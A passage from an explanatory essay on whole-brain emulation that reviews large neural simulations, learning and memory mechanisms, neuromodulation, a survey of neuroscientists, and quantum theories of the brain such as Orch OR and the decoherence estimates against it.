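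The finished model reproduced several results without further tuning. The simulated slice produced slow bursts of activity about once a second, as slices of living cortex often do. When the team lowered the simulated calcium concentration from the level typical of slice experiments to that of a living brain, irregular firing replaced the bursts. Recordings from real slices confirmed this prediction. Near the transition, a change in calcium of only 0.15 millimoles per litre made the neurons' activity much less synchronised.

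This is good evidence that a modeller can get a tissue's general behaviour right from sparse data, though it is not evidence about individual brains. The team built 42 versions, including seven from the same average measurements with different random wiring, and found that their overall properties varied little. Two people's cortices would differ in exactly the details that the method randomises. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the reconstruction shows some of the species-typical activity of criterion 3 in a small piece of tissue, but it could not meet criterion 5 at any size.

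The Blue Brain Project ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 with Swiss federal funding. It says it completed its mission by developing the main algorithms needed to build "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain". An independent foundation has offered the project's tools to other researchers since 2025. The project's *Press Resources* list a final total of 70 million modelled neurons, about as many as a mouse brain has, and 88 billion synapses. But the project developed a way to fill a brain-shaped volume with plausible neurons, not a copy of any mouse's brain, and nobody has shown that the result behaves like a mouse.

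### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest simulation of this kind ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), it covered the whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who led the work with Tadashi Yamazaki, told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. He said much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time, and he thought a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku.

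The neurons are simpler than the number of compartments suggests. Neulite's *Publication* confirms that the team used "perisomatic" models, which have 10 kinds of active conductance, all at the cell body, according to the Allen Institute's *Biophysical Models*. The dendrites have realistic shapes but conduct signals passively. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the simulator gives each neuron an artificial axon, places synapses at random within set rules, and accepts only constant current as outside input. Its one type of synapse opens and closes on a fixed schedule regardless of voltage, so it lacks the NMDA effect that made Beniaguev's cell so hard to imitate.

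Most of the simulation's computing power therefore goes to compartments, even though it leaves out much of the dendritic computation that might justify them. A model that needs far less computing power could probably imitate these particular neurons. The achievement is in computing, and Arkhipov presents it that way. He told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and that it still lacks learning, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Adding each of these would require much more data than anyone has collected.

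### Different settings, same behaviour

The lack of data is especially serious for ion channels, because each compartment needs a density for every channel type and ordinary scans of dead tissue do not show these densities. Modellers usually search for densities that reproduce recorded activity, but many different sets of densities can fit the same recordings. The fly modellers had the same problem with their parameters, and their simulated T4c cells sometimes preferred the wrong direction of motion.

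The classic demonstration is *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004), which modeled a circuit that drives a steady three-part rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. It simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, with different combinations of synaptic strengths and channel densities. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a rhythm like the animal's, and some with nearly identical rhythms had very different settings.

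Degeneracy partly helps emulation, because if evolution has produced circuits that work with many different settings, a modeller may not need the exact values. Blue Brain's results also suggest this. When Markram and colleagues transferred one inhibitory neuron's channel densities to differently shaped cells of the same type, about 80% of the resulting models still behaved acceptably. For inhibitory cells of other types, about 60% did.

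Two neurons that behave alike under one set of conditions may respond differently under another. Suppose a neuron at rest has one unit of sodium conductance, with E_Na at +50 millivolts, and ten units of potassium conductance, with E_K at −90. Its voltage settles at the average of the two, weighted by conductance, which is (1 × 50 − 10 × 90)/11, or about −77 millivolts. In neuron A, channel type X supplies eight of the ten potassium units and type Y supplies two. In neuron B, the proportions are reversed. Both rest at −77 millivolts and respond identically to a small current. If a drug then blocks every X channel, neuron B moves only to −74 millivolts, while A rises to −43, which is high enough to make many neurons fire.

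Heat can also expose hidden differences, because it speeds up some channels more than others. Eve Marder's laboratory has warmed the stomach circuits of individual crabs and found that rhythms that look alike at normal temperatures break down differently when the circuits get too hot. An upload's builders could keep its simulated temperature constant and its bloodstream free of drugs, but the upload would still have to learn. How synapses change depends on voltage and calcium inside the dendrites, so two models with identical spikes could learn different things from the same experience.

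Averaging measurements from many animals doesn't solve the problem. If a circuit works whenever two conductances multiply to 9, then 1 and 9 work, and so do 9 and 1, but their averages, 5 and 5, don't, because they multiply to 25. Modellers can do better by recording the same cell under several conditions, such as at different temperatures or with particular channels blocked, and keeping only the settings that fit every recording. This is feasible in samples of living tissue, but not in a brain that has already been preserved and sliced. To emulate that brain, the builders would have to assume that each of its cells follows the same rules as the samples.

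## Biochemistry: modulators, glia and the rules of learning

How a synapse changes with experience depends on chemistry that compartment models mostly leave out. Levels 6 to 10 of Fiala's ladder add this chemistry in stages, from the concentrations of small molecules down to single molecules.

Whether an emulation needs any of this depends on how long it has to run. In a ten-second test, a modeller can treat anything that changes over hours as constant, but an upload has to learn and remain recognisably the same person for years.

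### From milliseconds to months

A spike lasts about a millisecond. Repeated spikes make a synapse temporarily stronger or weaker, and Sandberg and Bostrom say one to three extra variables per synapse can usually represent this. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours. Dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on which many synapses sit, can appear or vanish within hours to days, though most last for months. Dendrites grow and retract branches over months, and a few brain regions add new neurons over weeks.

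Most large models leave out everything after the first few seconds. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues and the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku both keep the strength of every synapse fixed ("frozen weights"). A person emulated this way might follow a sentence, because ongoing activity can hold information briefly, but would form no lasting memory of it. Such a model could still meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation.

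In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimated how likely an emulation was to need various complications, and how much trouble each would cause.

| Feature | Likelihood that emulation needs it | Difficulty of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Very likely | Minor |
| Transmitters and modulators not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor |
| Ion channels not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor |
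| Diffusion of signals between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| The body's chemical environment | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and remodelling of connections | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | Possible | Minor |
| Electric fields between neighbouring neurons | Possible | Medium |

The "minor" ratings are based on the assumption that undiscovered transmitters and channels will resemble known ones. They measure how hard it is to add another variable to a model, and finding the right values for that variable could be much harder.

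### Chemicals that spread between cells

Neuromodulators affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness, so Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably has to include all their interactions. When they wrote, biologists knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. They expected about 50 more to turn up within roughly 20 years, judging by the number of receptors with no known partner.

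Suppose a modulator closes some of a neuron's potassium channels. Its concentration c could simply change the potassium conductance in the Hodgkin-Huxley equation:

g_K(c) = g_K · (1 − a · c/(c + K))

Here a is the largest fraction of the conductance that the modulator can remove, and K is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect. If a is 0.6 and c equals K, the conductance falls by 30%. The calculation takes little computing power, but someone has to measure a and K for each modulator and type of cell, and find out what happens when several modulators act at once.

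The concentration itself follows a diffusion equation:

∂c/∂t = D∇²c − kc + R

D sets how fast the chemical spreads, k how fast cells remove it, and R how much they release. The range of the signal determines how finely the modeller must divide the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single release is detectable up to 20 micrometres away. Nitric oxide, which passes through membranes, can reach 100 to 200 micrometres. Cubes 10 micrometres wide might be small enough for dopamine, and a human brain holds about 1.4 trillion of them. Cubes 50 micrometres wide might be small enough for nitric oxide, which cuts the number to about 11 billion.

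The brain receives hormones, nutrients and other chemicals from the body. Perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules are relevant, but their concentrations mostly change no faster than once a second, so a fairly simple model of the bloodstream could supply them.

### Signals missing from the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of how much a wiring diagram misses. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording calcium activity across the head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity, either directly or through intermediate cells.

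The team then simulated the same experiment using the worm's connectome, with the sign of each connection estimated from gene expression. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more. But across all pairs its R² was below zero, meaning it was less accurate than predicting the average response every time. Fitting the strengths and signs of the wired connections to the measurements helped, but agreement remained poor.

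Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides from containers called dense-core vesicles, and the peptides diffuse to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that had trouble releasing these vesicles. They found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. The neuron RID strongly affected three types of cell that the wiring model predicted would not respond, and these responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

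Peptides do not explain most of the mismatch, though. The wiring model fitted the mutants better than it fitted normal worms, but still poorly. Errors in the model's assumptions about timing and synaptic strength could explain much of the rest. The experimental worms were also immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them much slower than normal worms even when free to move.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps which neurons could signal to each other through peptides. The team started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor, and kept 92 pairings of peptide and receptor genes that worked at low concentrations. They then used gene-expression data to find which neurons make each peptide and which make its receptor. They counted two neurons as connected if the first makes a peptide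 that the second can detect and their fibres run close enough together.

The worm's peptide map contains 34% of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic map, even when it includes only signals between neurons whose fibres share a bundle. Only about 5% of the neuron pairs linked by peptides also have a chemical synapse between them. One pair of neuron types has 18 different peptide-receptor pairings. A cell called CAN has many peptide connections but no chemical synapses, and worms die without it.

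These are potential connections, and a neuron that makes a peptide may seldom release it. Many peptides probably adjust how cells respond over minutes or hours rather than making them fire. But some of the signals that Randi and colleagues measured arrived in under a second, so a modeller cannot always treat peptides as a constant background, even in a short simulation. The simplest way to model a fast peptide signal would be to add a connection with its own strength and delay. The team's measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, which suggests that this can work without modelling the chemistry.

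This evidence raises the 2008 estimate for diffusion between cells from "somewhat likely" to very likely, at least for worms. How far it applies to people is less clear. Randi and colleagues point out that peptides may be especially useful to a small animal, because diffusion over longer distances is slow. But according to studies that Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite, most if not all neurons in the mouse cortex make several peptides and several peptide receptors.

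### Glia and electric fields

Glia respond to neuromodulators, pass waves of calcium to one another and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. If an emulation must reproduce this activity in detail, it would have to represent individual glial cells, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would increase storage at least tenfold. Computation would increase much less, because glial calcium changes over seconds and the model could update it far less often than a neuron's voltage. If glia mainly regulate the fluid around neurons, tracking a few slowly changing concentrations in each small region might be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the functional importance of glia as poorly understood, so there is little reason to raise or lower their rating of "possible".

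Neurons can also affect their neighbours electrically without a synapse. When a neuron fires, current flows through the surrounding fluid, and where cells are tightly packed, some of it passes through neighbouring neurons and makes them more or less likely to fire. In most of the brain, fluid and the insulation around axons limit this effect, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to matter only in certain places, such as the olfactory system. A modeller could divide the brain into the same 10-micrometre cubes and calculate the electric field in each. For the whole brain, this would take about 10 terabytes of memory and roughly as much processing as compartment models of all the neurons and glia. Limiting the calculation to densely packed regions would take much less memory and processing. The worm experiments provide no evidence on whether even this limited calculation is necessary.

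### Rules for changing a synapse

Experiments on pairs of neurons suggest a simple learning rule. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse between them strengthens, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse weakens. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) reports that the effect disappears when the spikes are more than about 40 to 60 milliseconds apart. Animals can connect events much further apart than that.

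Modellers often bridge the gap with a temporary trace at each synapse:

dE/dt = −E/τ + P(t)

dw/dt = M(t) · E

P(t) represents pairs of spikes that occur close together in time, and E is the trace they leave, which fades with time constant τ. The synapse's strength w changes only if a modulator such as dopamine, at level M, arrives before the trace is gone. If τ is 5 seconds and a reward comes 5 seconds after the spikes, 37% of the trace remains. This rule adds one variable per synapse and lets a model learn from delayed rewards.

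A five-second trace cannot explain everything animals learn. An animal that drinks saccharin once can learn to avoid it even if sickness comes 12 hours later, when the trace has shrunk by a factor of e^8640. Slower chemistry inside the cell can account for some of this learning. For delays of up to three hours, it depends on a protein in one area of the cortex staying chemically modified throughout. A model could represent that protein with a slowly decaying variable, but it would still have to account for why the animal associates the sickness with the drink and not with everything else it did in the meantime.

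Spacing is a further problem. Animals generally learn at the same rate when the delay between two events and the time between trials grow in proportion. In one set of experiments that Gershman describes, spacing out bursts of stimulation strengthened synapses more, but the benefit was gone when the bursts were ten minutes apart. A rule that fits synapses in a dish could therefore wrongly predict how a living animal learns.

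Some changes also need newly made proteins to last. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite evidence that temporarily blocking protein production during or just after training disrupts memory formation, while blocking it six or more days later does not impair recall. A model of gene expression might need only one number for each cell's supply of new proteins and a temporary tag at each recently active synapse that lets the synapse use them. Sometimes so few molecules are involved that chance determines whether a gene switches on. The model can represent this with random numbers, without simulating each molecule's path.

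To simulate the growth and removal of synapses, an emulation needs rules for when a connection forms or disappears, and a record of which axons and dendrites lie close enough to connect. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to take little computing power compared with simulating neural activity. They suggest that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably ignore the birth of new neurons. An upload that lives for decades would need rules for forming and removing synapses, or it would have to store everything it learned in the synapses it started with.

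### Where the brain keeps its memories

These rules are of little use if the scan misses the memories an upload should start with. Long-term memories survive deep hypothermic surgery, in which the brain's electrical activity can stop for a time, so they must have a stable physical basis. Most neuroscientists look for it in the pattern and strength of synapses. In experiments that Gershman reviews, researchers created, switched off and restored a fear memory in animals by using light to strengthen and weaken synapses. In another experiment, removing spines that had formed during learning disrupted the corresponding memory.

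Gershman argues that such results do not prove that synapses store memories, because damaging synapses would have the same effect if a memory were stored inside a cell that needed its synapses to express it. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, agree that conclusive evidence is missing but say that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, a reply to an earlier critic, calls the synaptic account the most empirically plausible one available but accepts that it may need modification.

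Memories can last a lifetime, but proteins at a synapse last only days, which is a difficulty for the synaptic account. Quanta Magazine's *The molecular bond that helps secure your memories* (2025) reports a possible solution that a team including Todd Sacktor and André Fenton published in 2024. In this proposal, a protein called KIBRA holds PKMζ, an enzyme that keeps synapses strong, at the synapses that were active during learning. As individual molecules break down, new ones replace them and the bond between the two persists.

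Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, propose that a cluster of several KIBRA-PKMζ pairs can act as a template for replacement molecules, while a single pair eventually falls apart and its information is lost. The team trained mice to avoid a part of a rotating arena where they received shocks. About four weeks later, they injected the hippocampus with a drug that, according to a predicted structure, stops pairs from joining into clusters. When tested two days later, after the drug had cleared, the mice had lost the memory. Each group had only five mice, and nobody has yet seen the clusters directly.

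A long-standing objection is that mice born without PKMζ can still form spatial memories. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues found in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* that a related enzyme takes over. When they removed both enzymes from the hippocampus, mice could still learn within a session but did not remember the next day. This largely answers the objection, though the team overlaps with the theory's proponents.

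Clusters of proteins belong to levels 8 and 9 of the ladder, but an emulation might not have to include them. If their job is to keep a synapse strong, a modeller can store the synapse's strength as a number, which doesn't decay in a computer. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, make the related point that an experiment on molecules doesn't show that memory has to be explained at that level. The clusters may be more useful to the people scanning the brain, who could label them to see which synapses are strong.

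The cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel's theory would have much worse consequences for emulation. He proposes that molecules inside neurons store facts, such as durations and distances, and that changes in synapses play no part in storage. Gershman describes an experiment that seems to favour this. Animals learned that a pleasant or unpleasant outcome came 5 seconds after a cue ended, and were then given that cue followed by a second one. They responded more strongly to the second cue than to the first, although only the first had been paired with the outcome. This makes sense if they had stored the interval and worked out that the second cue came closer to the outcome, but is hard to explain if they had only strengthened associations.

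If Gallistel is right, a perfect map of synapses would omit a person's memories, and the scan would have to read molecules inside each cell. But nobody has identified the molecular code, and Gershman thinks it would be odd for synaptic change to have no function when it may use around a tenth of the cortex's energy. He proposes that molecules store the brain's model of how things in the world cause sensations, while synapses store a fast way to infer those causes from the sensations. On that view, an emulation copied from synapses alone might recognise things correctly at first but lack the knowledge it needs to keep learning properly.

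The evidence favours synapses as the place where memories are stored, because researchers can create and remove particular memories by changing synapses. Gallistel's strongest point is that synaptic theories have trouble explaining how animals use stored times and places. That is a reason to look for further mechanisms, but it falls well short of showing that the memories are stored outside synapses.

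### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed two groups between August and October 2024. They received 33 responses (a 12.1% response rate) from researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 (7.3%) from people listed in the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference.

Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in which neurons connect and how strong their synapses are, rather than in finer molecular detail. Only 45.6% agreed that it would be theoretically possible to extract at least one specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain, even one that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed.

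The answers about scale were also less favourable to synapses than the 70.5% suggests. A majority thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This can be consistent with the synaptic theory, since a synapse's strength depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has. But respondents could support the theory without thinking that scans showing only shapes would be enough.

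The team also asked how likely it was that a brain preserved by an ideal version of an existing method would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among the memory researchers and 50% among the conference group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some respondents described their own answers as wild speculation. The survey is mainly evidence that there is no consensus on how much detail a scan needs, and the people who chose to respond may not be typical of the field.

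### One set of rules for everyone

Emulation would be much easier if researchers could work out the rules of learning once, for humans in general, and apply them to every scan. Each upload would combine the synapses from its own brain with a shared model of the chemistry. The idea is reasonable because everyone has much the same molecular machinery.

Two of the survey's questions bear on it indirectly. Respondents imagined a complete structural map of one animal's brain, together with recordings of activity from other members of its species. Their median probability that an emulation could reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40%. With detailed recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%. They evidently thought recordings from other animals would miss something, though the questions concerned existing memories and not how the emulation would learn new ones.

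Genetic experiments are more direct evidence that individuals differ in how they learn. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reviews studies in which deleting the KIBRA gene from certain neurons in adult mice impaired spatial memory, as did raising KIBRA in such neurons to about 2.5 times normal. KIBRA is also one of the genes linked to differences in human memory performance. Drugs and lack of sleep alter learning and mood, so even one person's learning rules are not entirely fixed.

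A shared library could still work if its rules had adjustable settings. The rule for strengthening a synapse might include the amount of KIBRA, which builders could estimate from a person's genes or from labelled tissue. A good test would be whether one rule, fitted to normal mice, correctly predicts the effects of too little and too much KIBRA. But genes alone may be a poor guide. When Tsokas and colleagues deleted the PKMζ gene in adult mice, the related enzyme rose to about four times its usual level in part of the hippocampus after training, and the mice remembered normally. A model based only on the missing gene would wrongly predict memory loss.

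Small errors in an emulation's settings don't necessarily grow without limit. Suppose a synapse's strength w changes according to dw/dt = P − Dw, where P is the rate at which experience strengthens it and D is the rate at which it decays. The strength settles at P/D. If the emulation's P is 10% too high, the synapse settles at a strength 10% too high. With a decay rate of 1% a day, about 63% of that error would appear in the first 100 days.

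The consequences depend on which synapses are affected. If all of them became 10% stronger, their relative strengths would stay the same, and the upload might keep its memories but become more excitable. If only excitatory synapses became stronger, the shift in balance between excitation and inhibition could make the whole network unstable. A milder imbalance could leave an upload that has the original person's memories but is more anxious or slower to learn.

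The builders could restart from the original scan with different settings, which no doctor can do with a patient. But to catch an error that takes 100 days to appear, they would have to run each version through months of simulated life. They would also need a way to tell the effects of a faulty learning rule from the changes that months of experience produce in anyone.

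## Quantum effects in the brain

The finest level on Fiala's ladder represents quantum interactions within and between molecules. Objects at that scale can be in a superposition, a combination of states, such as two different positions. Almost all neuroscientists think an emulation can ignore superpositions, but a few researchers, mainly physicists, have argued that the brain depends on them.

In one sense the brain is certainly quantum, because quantum mechanics determines how atoms bond and which ions fit through a channel. An emulation does not need to simulate this, because a modeller can measure how often a channel opens at each voltage and use that figure without calculating what its electrons do. Some stranger effects can be handled the same way. Birds may sense the Earth's magnetic field through a chemical reaction that depends on electron spins, but an emulated bird would need only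 a rule that converts the field's direction into the amount of each reaction product.

The claim that neurons use superpositions to compute is much bolder. If they do, an emulation might need a quantum computer, and a scan of preserved tissue might miss information the emulation needs. Others claim that consciousness depends on quantum states. If they're right, but behaviour doesn't depend on those states, an ordinary computer could run an upload that acts as the original person would but isn't conscious.

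### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff make both of these bolder claims in their 1990s theory of orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR).

Penrose's argument begins with a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules that can express basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that those rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, and that human understanding therefore cannot be the product of any computer program.

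The usual objection is that the Gödel statement is only guaranteed to be true if the rules are consistent. To be sure the statement was true, a mathematician whose brain followed a program would have to know that the program was consistent, and nobody knows that about their own brain. People also make mistakes, so the program might not be consistent. A computer can prove that if its rules are consistent, its own Gödel statement is true, and it is not clear that people can do better.

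Penrose next looks for a physical process that no computer could reproduce, and proposes that it occurs when superpositions collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, set out the rule. A superposition of mass in two arrangements collapses by itself after a time

t = ħ/E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with separating the two arrangements. More mass means a larger E_G and a quicker collapse. In the theory, each such collapse in the brain is a moment of conscious experience.

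No experiment has detected quantum collapse caused by gravity. Physicists can already explain why large objects never appear to be in two places at once without adding gravity to quantum mechanics. Even if gravity did cause collapse, the outcome might still be computable. Ma and Wang add that the theory does not explain why a particular collapse should feel like seeing red.

Hameroff proposed that the quantum effects occur in microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. Their walls are made of a protein called tubulin. In Orch OR, each tubulin can be in a superposition of two shapes, so it would act as a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. But microtubules occur throughout the body, so their presence in neurons doesn't suggest that they have a special role in thought.

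The theory also needs a very large number of tubulins to act together. In the original version, a superposition of about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins collapsed every 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. A 2014 version allows collapses every 10⁻⁷ seconds, which requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins. Most critics doubt that a superposition of either size could last long enough in a warm, wet brain.

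### How long a superposition lasts

A superposition stops having any detectable effect once its surroundings carry information about which state the object is in. This is called decoherence, and a single collision with a passing molecule can cause it. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimates how quickly it happens in neurons and microtubules.

When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross the membrane of its axon. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have a million ions both inside and outside the membrane, roughly 10 nanometres apart. A water molecule that hits one of these ions reveals its position to within about 0.03 nanometres, which easily distinguishes inside from outside. Each ion undergoes such a collision about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes after about

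10⁻¹⁴ / 10⁶ = 10⁻²⁰ seconds

A spike takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds, so the superposition would be gone long before the neuron had finished firing.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a disturbance that carries about 1,000 units of charge along the tube. If the disturbance were in two places at once, the electric pull on the nearest ion would differ between the two positions, and this alone would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The disturbance takes far longer, about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds, to cross even a short microtubule.

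In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but said that Orch OR does not need them to be. They also objected that Tegmark had analysed the wrong microtubule model. In Orch OR, the two shapes of a tubulin differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, ten million times less than the separation Tegmark assumed. With this and other corrections, they calculated that superpositions in microtubules could last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that ordered water and a gel of actin, another structural protein, might shield the microtubules and extend this to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

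Their criticism of the model is fair, but the new figure doesn't make Orch OR plausible. Their formula gives a superposition lifetime of about 10⁻⁴ seconds when it uses the electric dipole moment of one tubulin and a separation of 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Orch OR needs billions of tubulins in one superposition, which should decay far sooner because the surroundings have many more chances to disturb it. The estimates also depend heavily on their assumptions. A calculation in *Quantum Models of Mind* gives 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for microtubules.

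Hagan and colleagues also objected that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, when heat should destroy them faster. This happens because Tegmark made the simplifying assumption that the position of each surrounding ion was as definite as quantum mechanics allows. That assumption favours the theory by making decoherence slower, and a more realistic one would shorten the time superpositions last.

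Tegmark also argued that any undiscovered quantum process would decohere as soon as it interacted with neurons. This argument is less persuasive against quantum computing in the brain, because a quantum computer can work in isolation and then deliver an ordinary answer. A hypothetical quantum process in a cell could do the same if it were isolated enough to finish its work.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp argued in 2006 that neurobiology offers plenty of ordinary ways to compute, and that nothing observed in the brain seems to require quantum computation.

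### Light in microtubules

Recent experiments have looked directly for quantum effects in microtubules. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Many such molecules emitting together can emit faster than any of them would alone, a quantum effect called superradiance. *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) reports a test for this effect using purified protein from pig brains, in solution at room temperature. Free tryptophan re-emitted 12.4% of the photons it absorbed, compared with 10.6% for tryptophan in separate tubulin units and 17.6% in assembled microtubules.

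Superradiance would produce such an increase, but the team did not measure how quickly the light was emitted, which would be a more direct test. Its results for larger structures come from simulations. In a simulated centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules, the brightest state emitted light about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan. This fell to about 20 times as fast when the team included random variation comparable to thermal energy at room temperature.

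*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, a 2026 paper calling for direct measurements of quantum coherence in microtubules, overstates the measured increase. It compares the 17.6% with 6.8% for tubulin, but only the 6.8% figure includes light absorbed by other amino acids.

In a related 2023 experiment, Kalra and colleagues found that energy from absorbed light travelled about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules. This is less than the length of a single tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026), the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance the energy travelled to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. Kalra's team attributed the reduction to a change in how the surrounding material screens electric forces, which many molecules could cause.

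These experiments show that microtubules have interesting optical properties. To matter for emulation, the effects would have to occur in living neurons without an ultraviolet lamp and affect when the neurons fire or how they learn. A modeller could still include them as an ordinary rule unless the result depended on superpositions too large for a classical computer to track.

### Drugs and anaesthesia

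If anaesthetics work by disrupting quantum states in microtubules, drugs that stabilise microtubules might counteract them. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested such a drug on eight rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. Under the anaesthetic isoflurane, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright than they had before receiving the drug.

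Every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the animals might have developed a tolerance to isoflurane. The team estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay. But when it excluded eight outlying sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the delay was only 13 to 43 seconds, and tolerance could account for most of that range. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer in late sessions than in early ones, although their sessions were spread over about 70 days.

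*Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of several drugs, gave mixed results. Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, made mice more sensitive to isoflurane, and the concentration at which half of them lost the reflex fell from 0.97% to 0.75%. Paclitaxel, another stabilising drug, raised that concentration slightly, from 0.98% to 1.05%. Neither drug significantly changed how long the mice took to lose the reflex.

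Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat study, wrote in *Conscious active inference II* (2025) that the mouse study had "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane. The drugs do seem to interact with it, but in opposite directions, so a simple explanation based on stabilising microtubules is less likely.

Even a consistent delay would be weak evidence for quantum computation, because microtubules also carry supplies to synapses. Khan and colleagues accept that their result could fit ordinary theories. Isoflurane has other targets, including a calcium channel called RyR1, as *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) reports. Researchers would have to show that anaesthetics disrupt a quantum state in living neurons, and that this disruption, rather than any chemical side effect, causes unconsciousness.

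### Nuclear spins and brain scans

The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed in 2015 that the brain stores quantum information in the spins of phosphorus nuclei. Nuclei interact weakly with their surroundings, so their superpositions could last much longer than those of ions. He suggested that small clusters of calcium and phosphate might protect the spins for seconds or minutes, and that linked clusters in different neurons could make those neurons release neurotransmitter together.

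Ma and Wang describe an experiment that tested this idea with two isotopes of calcium, only one of which has nuclear spin. Lowering calcium in the brains of anaesthetised mice deepened the anaesthesia, and both isotopes reversed the effect equally well. Other studies have found that some isotopes of xenon and lithium affect animals differently, but chemical reactions that depend on spin could explain this without any long-lived quantum memory.

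In 2022, Kerskens and López-Pérez reported unusual MRI signals in people's brains, synchronised with the heartbeat, which they interpreted as a sign of entanglement between nuclear spins. Particles are entangled when their joint state can't be broken down into a separate state for each particle. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce similar signals. Ma and Wang found no independent replication, and concluded that no quantum theory of consciousness is yet convincing on all three of physical feasibility, explanatory power and testability.

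### What uploading would require if the theory were true

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain contains about 10¹⁶ microtubules. Suppose each held one qubit and all of them were entangled. Recording 10¹⁶ ordinary bits takes only 10¹⁶ zeros and ones, but describing a general entangled state of n qubits takes a separate number, called an amplitude, for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of zeros and ones. At 300 qubits, there are already more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe. For 10¹⁶ qubits, the number of amplitudes would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ digits long.

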